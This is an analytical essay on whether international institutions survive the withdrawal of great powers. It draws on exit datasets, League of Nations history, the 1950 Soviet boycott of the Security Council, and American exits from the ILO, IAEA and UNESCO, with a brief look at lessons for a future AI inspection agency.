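He also tried the size of the American economy as a measure and found no significant effect, which he took as a sign that relevance has to be judged issue by issue. That is fair, but it does not answer the objection. American GDP in a given year is the same for every institution, so it does not measure whether the United States holds half of what matters to a particular institution or very little. A better test would use figures from before each exit, such as the American share of emissions, warheads or funding. Until someone runs that test, the 29 points are probably best read as an upper estimate, though the direction of the effect is plausible and the bauxite case supports it.

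Other results depend on the choice of measure. Institutionalization has a significant effect when measured as a combined index, but delegation to a bureaucracy, a large staff and precise rules do not have significant effects when tested separately. The number of powers matters in Heinkelmann-Wild's model, but their share of the membership does not. He described the paper as work in progress and said he still had to address selection, the possibility that the institutions the United States leaves differ from those it stays in.

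In *Multilateralismus ohne Amerika?*, an essay based on his doctoral thesis, Heinkelmann-Wild (2025) argues that the first Trump administration left disliked institutions only where it could neither shape nor block decisions. Where it had influence, as in NATO and the World Bank, it complained and demanded reforms instead. Heavy dependence on American money is one source of such influence. If this pattern holds more generally, the United States tends to stay in the institutions that need it most, and the survival record comes disproportionately from those that could manage without it. An institution that depends on one great power would therefore be less likely to survive that power's withdrawal than the averages suggest.

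### A less comfortable count

The dataset has since grown, and Heinkelmann-Wild's *ExitUS Dataset* describes more than 160 American exits between 1945 and 2024. The 2025 essay sorts the outcomes of 110 cases into three categories instead of two.

| Outcome after the American exit | Cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support from other states held steady | 32 | 29% |
| The institution survived but decayed | 62 | 56% |
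| The institution failed | 16 | 14% |

This is much gloomier than the 2021 figure of 65%. The two sets of cases must overlap heavily, so the difference probably reflects stricter coding more than worsening conditions. Both counts are consistent with most abandoned institutions surviving, since 94 of the 110 did. They differ on how many survive undamaged, and here the later figures deserve more weight because they separate damage from failure. The UN agency for Palestinian refugees, for example, survived when the first Trump administration stopped its funding, but other states followed the American example and the agency had to cut its services considerably.

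*(De-)Coding "America First"* (Heinkelmann-Wild 2025, *International Affairs*) examined 41 instances in which the first Trump administration contested 24 institutions, and judged the institutions largely resilient. Contesting an institution includes criticizing it and demanding reform, so the count covers some institutions that the United States never left. According to a summary of *Trump's defiance of international institutions* (2026), a post on the *International Affairs* blog, only a minority suffered a serious decline or collapse.

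Even the three-way count does not directly measure whether an institution does its job or how much of the regulated activity it still covers. Better performance measures exist only for small samples. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point to data on the output of 18 organizations and the vitality of 67 regional economic organizations, out of more than 500.

### Whether leavers come back, and what leaving costs them

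Many exits are temporary. States later rejoined in 40% of the withdrawals that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied. Economically powerful states rejoined after 53 of 108 withdrawals, or 49% (a slightly different count from the 100 exits in their model). The United States rejoined six of the 12 organizations it left between 1919 and 2011. It returned between five and 52 years after announcing its withdrawal, with a median of 14, so a secretariat that plans for a member's return may have to manage without that member's money for a long time.

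In the same study, organizations were also more likely to survive if the state that left eventually returned. Part of this correlation is automatic, since a state cannot rejoin an organization that no longer exists, so it does not establish that persuading a state to return saves an organization.

Threats to leave an institution are often bargaining tools. Both the replacement of the North American Free Trade Agreement and the higher contributions by NATO's European members followed American threats to leave. A state that wins enough concessions this way does not withdraw, so datasets of withdrawals miss institutions that a great power changed without leaving.

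States that withdraw face some penalties. In research that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas summarize, Zorzeta Bakaki and Tobias Böhmelt found that states which left economic organizations were less likely to conclude bilateral trade agreements the following year. Averell Schmidt found that states which withdrew from treaties gained a reputation for inconsistency, and that other members of those treaties then ratified fewer new ones with them. These penalties are averages over many states, and a great power whose market or protection others need may face smaller ones. The penalties can also be small when other agreements serve the same purpose. Clint Peinhardt and Rachel Wellhausen found that states which withdrew from investment treaties kept most of their legal protections through overlapping treaties.

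### Whether one exit encourages others

In their earlier work on withdrawals between 1975 and 2014, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that one member's departure makes others more likely to leave, and that this contagion was among the main drivers of exit. After Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, however, surveys showed that support for European integration rose in other member states. Stefanie Walter's work suggests that voters there became warier of leaving as they watched Britain's difficulties. She describes how an exit encourages others to leave when it goes well and deters them when it goes badly.

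The remaining members can influence which effect prevails. Ignacio Jurado, Sandra León and Walter argue that a generous settlement for the leaver makes further exits more attractive. The concessions most likely to bring a great power back may therefore also lead other members to conclude that they would benefit from leaving.

The British evidence does not apply easily to most institutions. Leaving the European Union disrupted trade, investment and the right to work abroad, and voters could see the effects. Few people would notice if their country left a body that studies rubber markets, so little deters their government from following a great power out. In the interview with Louis, Heinkelmann-Wild mentions that Argentina followed the United States out of the World Health Organization, and that Russia cited the American departure from the Open Skies Treaty to justify its own. Brazil threatened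 to leave the Paris climate agreement, but the European Union used its economic power to keep it in. These examples cannot establish how often governments imitate a withdrawal, but they suggest that imitation depends on whether another power is prepared to penalize leaving.

### Many exits at once

Both datasets treat exits largely as separate events. The 2021 study covers 115 American exits over 76 years, or about 1.5 a year. At that rate, the 66 American exits of January 2026 would have taken more than 40 years. They followed several others in 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

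Heinkelmann-Wild attributes resilience largely to other powers that step in. In his model, Germany raises the odds of resilience for every institution it belongs to. But 66 institutions may need help from the same German aid budget and diplomatic service in the same year. Earlier cases don't show how much each remaining power's effect shrinks when many institutions need its help at once.

European governments and the European Union, which filled most of the gaps left by the first Trump administration's exits, also seem less willing to do so now. In an interview published as LMU's *As US disengagement puts global institutions to the test, what's sustaining them* (2025), Heinkelmann-Wild said that Europe's practical response to the second administration had been weaker. He attributed this to the rise of right-wing populism, the political and economic effects of the pandemic, and the threat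 from Russia, which diverts money to defense and makes Europeans reluctant to provoke Washington. He also expects American disengagement to continue in part under future presidents of either party, in which case past rates of return may overstate the chance that the United States will rejoin.

The ExitUS data cover only withdrawals by the United States, a liberal democracy throughout the period studied. Heinkelmann-Wild chose the years after 1945 partly because they had no great-power war. His averages may not apply to an exit by China, or to one made during a war between major powers. The League of Nations faced departures by several great powers in the years before such a war.

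## The League of Nations and the Security Council of 1950 after great powers left

A case history can show how a departure affected an institution and the order of events, which statistical averages leave out. It may reveal, for example, that the institution was already failing when the member left. It can't show how often institutions survive, partly because historians write most about dramatic cases, such as the League of Nations and the UN Security Council of 1950. The League lost most of its great powers and failed to prevent a world war, while the Council organized the defense of South Korea during a boycott by a permanent member.

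### The League's empty chairs

The victors of the First World War founded the League in 1920 to prevent another. Its treaty, the Covenant, committed members to respect each other's territory and to act together against an aggressor. President Woodrow Wilson had championed the League, but the US Senate rejected the treaty in November 1919 and again in March 1920. Patrick recounts that when the League's Council first met, in Paris in January 1920, the French hosts set out an empty chair for the United States.

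Britain, France, Italy and Japan had permanent seats on the League's Council, and Germany and the Soviet Union received them when they joined. By the end of 1939, only Britain and France still had theirs.

| Power | Joined | Exit | What came before the exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Never | Senate votes of 1919 and 1920 | A dispute at home over sovereignty |
| Japan | 1920 | Gave notice in March 1933 | Its invasion of Manchuria in 1931 |
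| Germany | 1926 | Gave notice in October 1933 | A dispute over disarmament |
| Italy | 1920 | Gave notice in December 1937 | Its invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 |
| Soviet Union | 1934 | Expelled in December 1939 | Its invasion of Finland two weeks earlier |

The League's membership peaked at 58 between September 1934 and February 1935, after Japan and Germany had announced their departures. That figure excludes both, although the Covenant bound a departing state for two years after it gave notice. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that 23 members remained when the League dissolved in April 1946, but they probably counted only founding members. *Member states of the League of Nations* lists 23 of the 42 founders as still members in 1946 (24 with Free France). Of the 21 states that joined later, seven were no longer members. That leaves about 37 members, a little over a third below the peak.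 Some of the lost members had not chosen to leave, but had been annexed by Germany, Italy or the Soviet Union.

### How much the exits mattered

Patrick considers the American absence the League's most damaging loss, because it left Britain and France alone to face Germany, Italy and Japan. It also weakened the League's economic sanctions. When members imposed sanctions on Italy in 1935, they left out oil, partly because American companies were not bound by League decisions and might have kept Italy supplied.

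But the League had other serious weaknesses. Council decisions generally required unanimity, and members insisted on judging for themselves whether an act was aggression and whether to respond. France proposed stronger commitments in the 1920s, but Britain defeated them because it feared the strain would make the League collapse. American membership would not have fixed this. In a public debate in 1919, A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, defended the League by pointing out that the United States would have a veto on its Council and no legal duty to enforce its decisions. If the United States had joined on those terms, it could still have stood aside over Manchuria, as it did from outside.

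The later exits seem to have resulted from the League's failure more than they caused it. Japan and Italy each invaded another country while still a member, saw that the others would not stop them, and then left. Germany is a partial exception, since it left before its main acts of aggression. All three governments had strong reasons to obstruct the League, so their departures might have made agreement easier for the remaining members, but they made little difference. The League did not intervene when Germany dismembered Czechoslovakia, because neither Britain nor France was willing to fight at that point.

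The League expelled only one member in its history, the Soviet Union, on 14 December 1939. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia Expelled by League Vote* reported a unanimous Council decision with four abstentions. The Zachor Foundation's *Soviet Union expelled from League of Nations* says the vote broke the League's rules, because only seven of the 15 Council members supported it, and three of those had joined the Council a day earlier. Both counts can be right if the other four members were absent or did not vote. The expulsion didn't save Finland, which made peace on Soviet terms three months later.

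The League's technical work lasted better. Governments that would not accept limits on their use of force still wanted statistics and disease reports. The International Labour Organization, which the same peace treaties created, lost 12 members around the two world wars but outlived the League. The League's health work passed to the World Health Organization. According to 1914-1918-online's *League of Nations and Japan* (2021), a Japanese official, Nitobe Inazō, established the League's committee on intellectual cooperation, the predecessor of UNESCO. Japan took part in some technical work until 1938, five years after giving notice of withdrawal. In 1940 the League's economic staff moved to Princeton, New Jersey, although the United States had never joined the League.

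### The Soviet walkout

The United Nations replaced the League's general rule of unanimity with a veto for a few states. In 1950 its Security Council had eleven members, five of them permanent: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Article 27 of the UN Charter required seven votes for any decision. On non-procedural matters, those seven had to include "the concurring votes of the permanent members."

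The Communists had won the Chinese civil war in 1949, but the Nationalist government, by then based on Taiwan, still held China's seat. On 10 January 1950 the Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, demanded the exclusion of the Nationalist delegate, Tsiang Tingfu, who was presiding that month. Tsiang postponed the question to a later meeting, the Council upheld his ruling by eight votes to two, and Malik walked out. Time's *Dear Mr. Secretary General* quotes him as calling the session "a parody of a meeting." He returned for the debate, but on 13 January the Council rejected his demand by six votes to three, with two abstentions, and he left again.

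The *Report of the Security Council to the General Assembly* (1950) summarizes what each side said that day. Malik announced that his government would not consider itself bound by any decision in which Tsiang took part. The American delegate replied that a permanent member's absence did not reduce the Council's powers, and cited Article 28 of the Charter, which requires the Council to be able to function continuously. The two governments had set out most of their legal positions five months before the war in Korea.

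The Security Council kept adopting resolutions during the Soviet boycott of 1950. The United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1950* lists seven from those months, three of them adopted before the Korean War began.

### Three resolutions on Korea

North Korean forces crossed the 38th parallel, the line dividing the two Koreas, on 25 June 1950. The Council met the same day without Malik.

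| Resolution | Date | Main content | For | Against | Abstaining or not voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 82 | 25 June | Found a breach of the peace; called for a ceasefire and a North Korean withdrawal | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 83 | 27 June | Recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the attack | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 84 | 7 July | Recommended that members place their forces under an American commander | 7 | 0 | 3 |

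In Resolution 82 the Council also asked all UN members for "every assistance" in carrying it out. Yugoslavia, which abstained, wanted to hear from North Korea before the Council assigned blame, but no other member voted for its proposal.

Two days later, a UN commission already in Korea reported that the North was carrying out a planned, full-scale invasion. Resolution 83 passed with exactly the seven votes it needed, including Tsiang's, so losing any one of them would have defeated it even without a veto. Yugoslavia voted against it and proposed mediation. Egypt and India did not vote because their delegates had no instructions, though India later accepted the resolution.

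Resolution 84, which Britain and France proposed, also received seven votes. It let the United States choose the commander and the force fly the UN flag. Because the Council only recommended sending help, each government could decide what to give. Britain, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands assigned warships, Denmark offered medical supplies, and many others promised little beyond verbal support.

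President Truman ordered American air and sea forces into action before the Council recommended force in Resolution 83, and the American delegate read out his announcement before the vote. In his message to Congress, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Special Message to the Congress Reporting on the Situation in Korea*, Truman explained the order as support for the resolution of 25 June. The Soviet government objected in a *Statement by the Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs of the USSR* (1950) that the Americans had intervened first and sought authority afterward. That sequence is correct for Resolution 83. The Council gave the American intervention legitimacy, allies and a command structure, but Washington made the decision to fight.

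### Whether an absent member can block a decision

On 29 June the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, cabled the UN that Resolution 83 had no legal force. He argued that it had only six valid votes, because Tsiang had no right to represent China. He also argued that the Charter required all five permanent members to concur, and that two of them, the Soviet Union and China, had been absent.

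The international lawyer Josef Kunz examined both objections in *Legality of the Security Council Resolutions of June 25 and 27, 1950* (Kunz, 1951). He granted that it was paradoxical for a government confined to Taiwan to represent China, but argued that only the Council could decide who sat on it, and it had not removed Tsiang. He added that Malik had in effect waived the objection by returning in August to preside over the Council while Tsiang still sat on it.

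The second objection was harder to answer. The US State Department argued that the Council could not function continuously, as Article 28 required, if one member could stop it by staying away. It also compared absence to abstention. Permanent members had often abstained, and the Council had not treated their abstentions as vetoes.

Kunz rejected the comparison because a precedent about abstention does not establish a rule for absence. He relied instead on an incident in 1946, when Gromyko walked out of a debate on Iran. The Council adopted a resolution by nine votes in his absence, and Gromyko did not dispute its legality when he returned. Kunz also noted that the Charter requires "all" the permanent members to ratify an amendment, while Article 27 refers only to "the" permanent members, which could mean those present and voting.

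That reading is reasonable, but Kunz acknowledged that the text could also support the Soviet one, and one earlier walkout is a weak precedent for sending armies to war. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a later survey of the Council's practice, likewise treats absence and abstention as separate questions. The International Court of Justice accepted the Council's practice on abstention in 1971, but it has not ruled on absence.

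In practice, the outcome did not depend on who won the legal argument, because the states that wanted to fight were already fighting. After Malik returned, he could block new decisions, but repealing the old ones would have taken seven votes, and the United States could have vetoed the repeal.

### The Soviet return and Uniting for Peace

The Council's presidency rotates every month, and the Soviet turn came in August 1950. The Soviet delegate, Malik, ended his country's boycott on 1 August by taking the chair. The Council met 14 times that month and passed no resolutions. According to the UN Security Council record, the delegate of Ecuador complained on 14 August that the president was exercising a kind of veto over the rules of procedure. After the presidency passed to Britain, Malik vetoed a condemnation of North Korea on 6 September, an inquiry into alleged American bombing of Chinese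 territory on 12 September, and a call for Chinese forces to leave Korea on 30 November.

The United States looked for a way around the veto. John Foster Dulles, then an American delegate, told the UN that its response in June had depended on three accidents: the Soviet Union was absent, American forces were stationed nearby in Japan, and a UN commission was in Korea to report what had happened. Dulles wanted to make these conditions permanent, Woolsey explains in *The "Uniting for Peace" Resolution of the United Nations* (1951).

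The General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution on 3 November 1950 by 52 votes to five, with India and Argentina abstaining. If disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Security Council from acting against a threat to peace, the Assembly can take up the matter at once and recommend collective measures. These measures can include armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Any seven Council members, or a majority of UN members, could call an emergency session within 24 hours. The resolution also created a commission to observe tense areas and asked member states to keep military units ready for UN service.

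The Soviet Union called the General Assembly's Uniting for Peace resolution illegal, and others had doubts. Article 11 of the Charter requires the Assembly to refer any question that requires action to the Security Council, so critics saw the resolution as a way to amend the Charter without following the formal procedure. Its defenders replied that the Assembly was only making recommendations, which the Charter allowed when the Council was not dealing with the matter. That answer is fairly persuasive, but it means that the Assembly cannot oblige any state to send troops.

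An early test of the new procedure came within weeks, after large Chinese forces had entered the war. Following the Soviet veto of 30 November, the question moved to the Assembly, where members spent two months on ceasefire proposals that China rejected. They found China guilty of aggression on 1 February 1951. In June 1950, the Council had recommended military help within two days of the first reports of an invasion. Woolsey doubted that the new procedure would work against a great power, since enforcing a decision against one could mean a world war.

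### Votes and the means to act on them

The boycott backfired on the Soviet Union, which failed to get the Nationalists removed and was absent when its veto would probably have stopped all three resolutions. It never boycotted the Council for that long again. The memory of Korea may have deterred it, though a government so often in the minority had good reason to attend and use its veto anyway. The deterrent also depends on the Council's rules. If they had required every permanent member to be present, Malik's absence would have blocked the resolutions as effectively as his veto.

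Even when members are free to vote, enforcement requires a great power that is able and willing to lead it, as Kunz observed, citing Britain's reluctance to act over Manchuria in 1931. The League's remaining powers faced the same problem after Japan and Germany left. In 1950, by contrast, the United States had troops in Japan and its government was determined to use them. Without them, the same seven votes would have produced little more than a condemnation.

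Both cases concern war, where the restraint of other states cannot make up for one aggressor, so an exit would probably do less harm to a body that pools money or sets technical standards. The Soviet boycott lasted less than seven months, and the Soviet Union remained a UN member, so it is weak evidence that the Council could have managed for years without it. The Council's success in June 1950 also offers little reason to think that an institution can restrain a great power that has left it, because the Council was acting against a Soviet ally rather than the Soviet Union itself.

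## American exits from the ILO, the IAEA and UNESCO, and what they changed

The Soviet Union ended its boycott of the Security Council in 1950 without getting the change it had demanded. Since the 1970s the United States has put similar pressure on three UN agencies, with the advantage of being the largest contributor to each. It got much of what it wanted from the International Labour Organization, some of it from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and very little from UNESCO after 2011.

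### The ILO without a quarter of its budget

The International Labour Organization (ILO) sets international standards for working conditions. Each member country sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference, two for the government, one for workers and one for employers, and each can vote independently. American unions and companies therefore had their own delegates, and considerable influence over whether the United States stayed.

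*The United States' Withdrawal from the International Labor Organization* (Beigbeder, 1979) traces the dispute to 1970, when a new director-general gave a senior post to a Soviet official and Congress temporarily withheld half of that year's dues. In 1974 the ILO's conference condemned Israel for racial discrimination and violations of union rights without first holding an expert inquiry. A year later it admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer. In November 1975 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger gave the two years' notice that the ILO required. When the notice expired, President Jimmy Carter ended American membership but offered to return once the ILO was "again true to its proper principles and procedures" (Carter, 1977, *International Labor Organization Statement on the Termination of U.S. Membership*).

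The American exit cost the ILO $42.3 million, a quarter of its planned budget of $169 million for 1978 and 1979. The organization cut $36.6 million and asked its members for the other $5.7 million. By June 1978, 30 governments had offered about $6.7 million, or about 16% of the lost American money, including $1 million each from Japan and Iraq. The ILO abolished 110 posts, ended a respected series of publications on labor law, and postponed a regional meeting in Africa until 1980. The dollar was also falling against the Swiss franc, so the ILO needed another $22.5 million to preserve the budget's real value, more than half the amount it had lost from the American exit.

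Israel and the Western countries did not follow the United States out, though some people had expected several of them to leave and set up a rival organization under American leadership. According to Beigbeder, Israel feared that Arab states and their supporters would block its readmission if it later wanted to return, and the Western governments probably thought they could do more as members.

### The threat and the exit compared

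The United States rejoined the ILO in February 1980, just over four years after giving notice. In *International Labor Organization Statement on the U.S. Decision To Rejoin the Organization*, Carter (1980) said that the members had taken steps on each of Kissinger's four complaints.

| Kissinger's complaint in 1975 | Position when the United States left in 1977 | Steps Carter reported in 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
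| Governments controlled many worker and employer delegates | No agreement on changing the ILO's structure | Measures to make these delegates more independent |
| The ILO condemned some countries' abuses and ignored others' | The conference failed to adopt a report criticizing the Soviet Union and others | Investigations in several countries, including the Soviet Union |
| The conference condemned countries without following its own procedures | A proposed filter for such resolutions failed | Stronger due process |
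| Unrelated political disputes took over debates | Fewer political resolutions | Less politicization in general |

The ILO made few concessions during the two years' notice of the American withdrawal, which suggests that the threat did not achieve more than the exit. *The United States and the ILO*, a British government paper from 1977, lists what the United States wanted from that year's conference: an end to follow-up on the 1974 resolution against Israel, a filter for political resolutions, and progress on the ILO's structure. It did not fully achieve any of these aims. The filter received 134 votes in favor and two against, with 219 abstentions. Because abstentions did not count toward the quorum, opponents could defeat a proposal by abstaining.

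The same rule helped Israel a year later. In June 1978, seven months after the American departure, a Libyan and Syrian resolution condemning Israel failed for lack of a quorum. Beigbeder thought the exit had played a part, but also that many members had grown tired of political disputes. An ILO expert group had also reported some improvement in the conditions of Arab workers. In May, the World Health Organization, which the United States had not left, condemned Israeli medical services in the occupied territories by 70 votes to 22. This is only one pair of votes, but it suggests that leaving the ILO had some effect there, though not the wider effect on other agencies that Washington wanted.

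Carter may also have overstated the improvements he listed, since he wanted to rejoin and had every reason to report success. He spoke only of "steps," and the ILO probably could not have resolved the first complaint. Beigbeder points out that worker and employer delegates in most member countries had never been independent of their governments, and that the United States had accepted this for decades.

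American politics is another possible explanation for both decisions. According to press reports that Beigbeder cites, Carter left partly to please unions, business and pro-Israel groups whose support he needed for an energy bill and the Panama Canal treaties. His secretary of state and national security adviser had wanted to give the ILO another year. The strongest advocate of leaving was George Meany, the head of the main American union federation, the AFL-CIO. Meany retired in November 1979, and three months later the United States rejoined with the federation's support. His retirement may have made rejoining easier, regardless of any changes at the ILO.

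*The Will to Develop Isn't Enough* (Williams, 2020), a history of the ILO during the Cold War, gives the exit more credit. It treats the loss of American membership as the catalyst for change and a way of restoring American control, but concludes that the ILO came out weaker. The budget alone doesn't show much lasting damage. *Sustaining Improved U.S. Participation in the International Labor Organization Requires New Approaches* (1984), by Congress's auditors at GAO, gives a budget of $254.7 million for 1984 and 1985, with the United States again paying 25%. Adjusted for American inflation, that was about what the ILO had planned to spend in 1978 and 1979.

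Leaving the ILO seems to have achieved more than threatening to leave, although a threat is sometimes enough, as it was at the Universal Postal Union in 2018. Carter's offer to return was probably essential, because the remaining members then knew roughly what they had to do to regain a quarter of their budget.

### A five-month walkout from the nuclear inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. That makes the United States' suspension of its participation in 1982 the closest precedent for a great power withdrawing from an agency that inspects AI developers.

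In June 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor near Baghdad. In response, the IAEA's members suspended technical assistance to Israel and agreed to consider the following year whether to suspend its membership rights. An American document from 1981, now at the National Security Archive, warned that an outright suspension would force the United States to leave the conference and reassess its participation.

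On 24 September 1982 the conference took a smaller step and rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials by a single vote. The Christian Science Monitor's *US tries to get back into UN's anti-A-bomb agency* explains that this had little practical effect, because the conference had only an hour left to run and Israel remained a member of the agency. The American delegation walked out anyway, and the United States suspended its participation and stopped paying its dues.

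By February 1983 the United States owed the IAEA $14.5 million. The agency had enough cash to last until November, but a long American absence would have forced it to cut spending and slow its inspections. Meanwhile, it kept working. Eight weeks after the walkout, its director-general, Hans Blix, reported that about 98% of the nuclear power plants outside the five nuclear-weapon states were under safeguards, meaning inspections and related checks (UN General Assembly, *71st Plenary Meeting*, 1982). The share had been the same in June.

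Blix's figure shows which plants the inspectors were responsible for, not how often or how well they inspected them. Still, coverage had not shrunk, and there was little reason for it to. The American walkout did not change the inspected countries' own agreements with the agency, and suppliers still normally insisted on safeguards before selling nuclear equipment or material.

The more immediate danger was losing expertise. Los Alamos and other American national laboratories did much of the research on better inspection methods. A congressional source told the Monitor that unless funding arrived by 1 April, the laboratories would break up their teams, setting the research back at least six months. Other members could have covered unpaid dues more easily than they could have replaced those laboratories.

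The United States returned to the IAEA in exchange for a small concession. Congress had allowed a $10 million payment on condition that the agency's board certify Israel's right to participate fully. Since Israel had never lost its membership, the agency could give that assurance without changing any rule. President Reagan lifted the boycott in late February, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (5)* (1983).

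The IAEA's record shows that members heard at the agency's next conference that the United States would suspend its participation again if they rejected Israel's credentials. Israel kept its membership, which was Washington's main aim, and the two threats probably helped. But the margin in 1982 had been one vote, so a small shift for almost any reason could have changed the result. One source in Washington told the Monitor that the walkout had "backfired," and an IAEA staff member said it had led to more political maneuvering, not less.

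American support for such agencies is in doubt again. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, writes that the United States is reportedly limiting funding for two leading nonproliferation agencies, although the State Department had identified both as serving American security.

The IAEA's experience is only partly reassuring for an AI agency. The American suspension lasted five months, too short a time for the money to run out. In 1982 the United States had about a third of the world's nuclear power plants, counting those under construction, but the inspectors' main task was to check states without nuclear weapons, and the walkout did not affect their access to those states. An AI agency would need to inspect the leading developers, and it might lose access to many of them if a great power left.

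### UNESCO's four American exits

The United States has had a less settled relationship with UNESCO than with either of the other two agencies.

| American exit | Share of UNESCO's money involved | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawal at the end of 1984 | 25% of dues | October 2003 |
| Funding stop from 2011 | About 22% of dues | Withdrew without resuming payment |
| Withdrawal at the end of 2018 | 22% of dues, already unpaid | July 2023 |
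| Withdrawal due on 31 December 2026 | 22% of dues, about 8% of all funds | |

The Reagan administration left UNESCO in 1984 over what it considered political bias, bad management, and plans for a "new world information order" that it feared would help governments control the press. Britain left a year later. UNESCO lost nearly another 5% of its budget and cut programs and staff. In 1987 Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, the director-general whom Western governments blamed, dropped his bid for a third term. His successor, Federico Mayor, moved UNESCO away from the information plan.

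The two departures probably hastened these changes, although Western members that had stayed also wanted M'Bow out. President George W. Bush did not announce a US return until September 2002, in the same UN speech in which he made his case against Iraq. He said that UNESCO had reformed, but it had made most of its reforms more than a decade earlier, so Washington's wish for diplomatic goodwill explains the timing better.

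In October 2011 UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member. American laws from the 1990s barred funding for any UN agency that did so, and the United States stopped paying at once. Israel also stopped paying. *Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026), a report for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, finds that UNESCO lost about $75 million in 2011 and had to cut about $188 million, or 29%, over the next two years. The cut exceeded the American share, probably because UNESCO also had to make up the shortfall from 2011. UNESCO reduced staff, trimmed its programs and postponed or canceled other work.

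The funding stop failed as leverage. UNESCO could have satisfied the law only by reversing Palestine's admission, which its members had no intention of doing. The United States stayed a member but lost its vote in the General Conference in 2013 under UNESCO's rules on arrears.

The first Trump administration gave notice in October 2017, citing the arrears, bias against Israel and a need for reform. The United States had paid nothing for years, so its departure at the end of 2018 cost UNESCO no more money. It rejoined in July 2023, while Palestine was still a member. The return was possible because Congress had allowed a waiver of the funding ban, and the Biden administration promised to repay about $612 million in arrears.

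In July 2025 the second Trump administration announced the now-pending US withdrawal from UNESCO, UN News reported in *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025). The administration accused UNESCO of bias against Israel and of sowing division, according to The Brussels Times' *UNESCO had expected US withdrawal, but still regrets it*.

### How UNESCO came to depend less on American money

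Audrey Azoulay, UNESCO's director-general in 2025, said the organization had expected the announcement of the American withdrawal and prepared for it. She put the American contribution at 8% of UNESCO's total budget, compared with 40% for some UN bodies, and was not considering layoffs at that stage. A Chinese news site published her statement in Chinese and English as *关于美国退出联合国教科文组织的声明*.

The 8% is consistent with the 22% in Goitsemang's report because the 22% refers only to dues. The budgets in that report show how the total changed relative to dues.

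| Two-year budget, in millions of dollars | 2010–2011 | 2016–2017 | 2024–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dues | 653 | 667 | 685 |
| Voluntary contributions | 463 | 392 | 1,090 |
| Other funds | Not listed | Not listed | 113 |
| Total | 1,116 | 1,059 | 1,888 |
| American dues, at 22%, as a share of the total | 13% | 14% (unpaid) | 8% |

UNESCO took years to become less dependent on American funding, and it did so by seeking voluntary contributions rather than higher dues from other members. It began looking for donations soon after the United States stopped paying in 2011, but budgeted voluntary contributions fell from $541 million in 2012–2013 to $392 million in 2016–2017 and didn't pass the earlier figure until 2018–2019. An institution that loses a major contributor without warning can't count on such donations to get it through the first few years.

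Donors also earmark about 85% of voluntary contributions for particular purposes, so UNESCO cannot simply use the new money to replace lost dues. If we count only dues and the remaining 15% of donations, the United States provided about 18% of the money UNESCO could allocate freely in 2024–2025. Including all of UNESCO's other funds would lower that share to about 16%. Either figure is a better measure than 8% of the flexibility UNESCO loses.

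Goitsemang warns that UNESCO could become a "project factory," in which donors' preferences replace the goals its members agreed on. Nearly half of UNESCO's personnel work on service contracts or as consultants, and some donor money already pays for staff and other core costs. UNESCO now depends less on one government and more on many donors, who can also change their minds. That is probably still an improvement, since the donors are unlikely to all leave at once. But managers were already warning that donations might shrink in 2025, after a record $496 million in 2024.

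UNESCO prepared well for the latest American exit but could not avoid a smaller budget. According to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Revised Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2026), UNESCO billed its members $342.7 million for 2026 but planned to bill $267.3 million for 2027, a drop of 22%. The lower figure leaves out the United States and Nicaragua, which is also leaving but pays very little. The other members thus chose a smaller UNESCO over higher dues for themselves. They also asked for a fallback plan that would limit spending over the two years to $534.6 million if the departing states did not pay for 2026. UNESCO had the same budget in 2020–2021, when the United States was last outside.

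The commission coordinates ocean research and tsunami warnings as part of UNESCO. Under the fallback plan, its regular budget would fall from $21.1 million in 2024–2025 to $16.3 million. All 34.5 of its regular-budget posts would survive, so the money for everything else would fall by 57%, from $9.0 million to $3.9 million. Its regular budget would still be larger than the $11.2 million it had in 2022–2023, partly because members have guaranteed it at least 3% of UNESCO's regular budget.

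UNESCO's members also approved a one-off supplement of $31 million for 2026–2027, mostly from money left over in an account for management costs. The commission will get only $500,000 of this, but expects it to help raise the number of communities certified as ready for a tsunami from 180 to 194. It describes the supplement as short-term relief that does not fix the underlying shortage. Goitsemang is gloomier than Azoulay and expects the exit to destabilize UNESCO's budget. The plans for 2026 and 2027 suggest that UNESCO can absorb this exit far better than it absorbed the funding stop of 2011, though it will do less work.

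### Reform or lost influence

The argument that leaving leads to reform rests mainly on the ILO and on UNESCO after 1984. In both, a large loss of money strengthened members who already wanted change. The present withdrawal may be having a similar effect. Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* (2025) summarizes a meeting where members discussed comprehensive reform alongside the impact of withdrawals. The *EU Statement on the UNESCO80 Roadmap* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), supports plans to make UNESCO more resilient and cost-efficient. But a cheaper UNESCO would address only some of the American complaints, and not the one about Palestine's membership.

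American pressure has worked best when it had a narrow aim that members could grant with a vote. In 1974 the Senate suspended payments to UNESCO because its members had left Israel out of their European group. At a meeting in November 1976, members admitted Israel to the group over Soviet objections, and the United States resumed paying without having had to threaten to leave. But the same meeting also condemned Israel's conduct in the occupied territories.

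Withdrawal exerts less pressure when it is repeated. When the United States left the ILO, a quarter of the organization's budget depended on its return. By 2025 UNESCO had already been through a long American absence, a funding stop and a second withdrawal, and it had arranged its finances on the assumption that another might follow. Its members also have less reason to make concessions to a government whose successor may reverse the decision to leave, or may leave again after the concessions are made.

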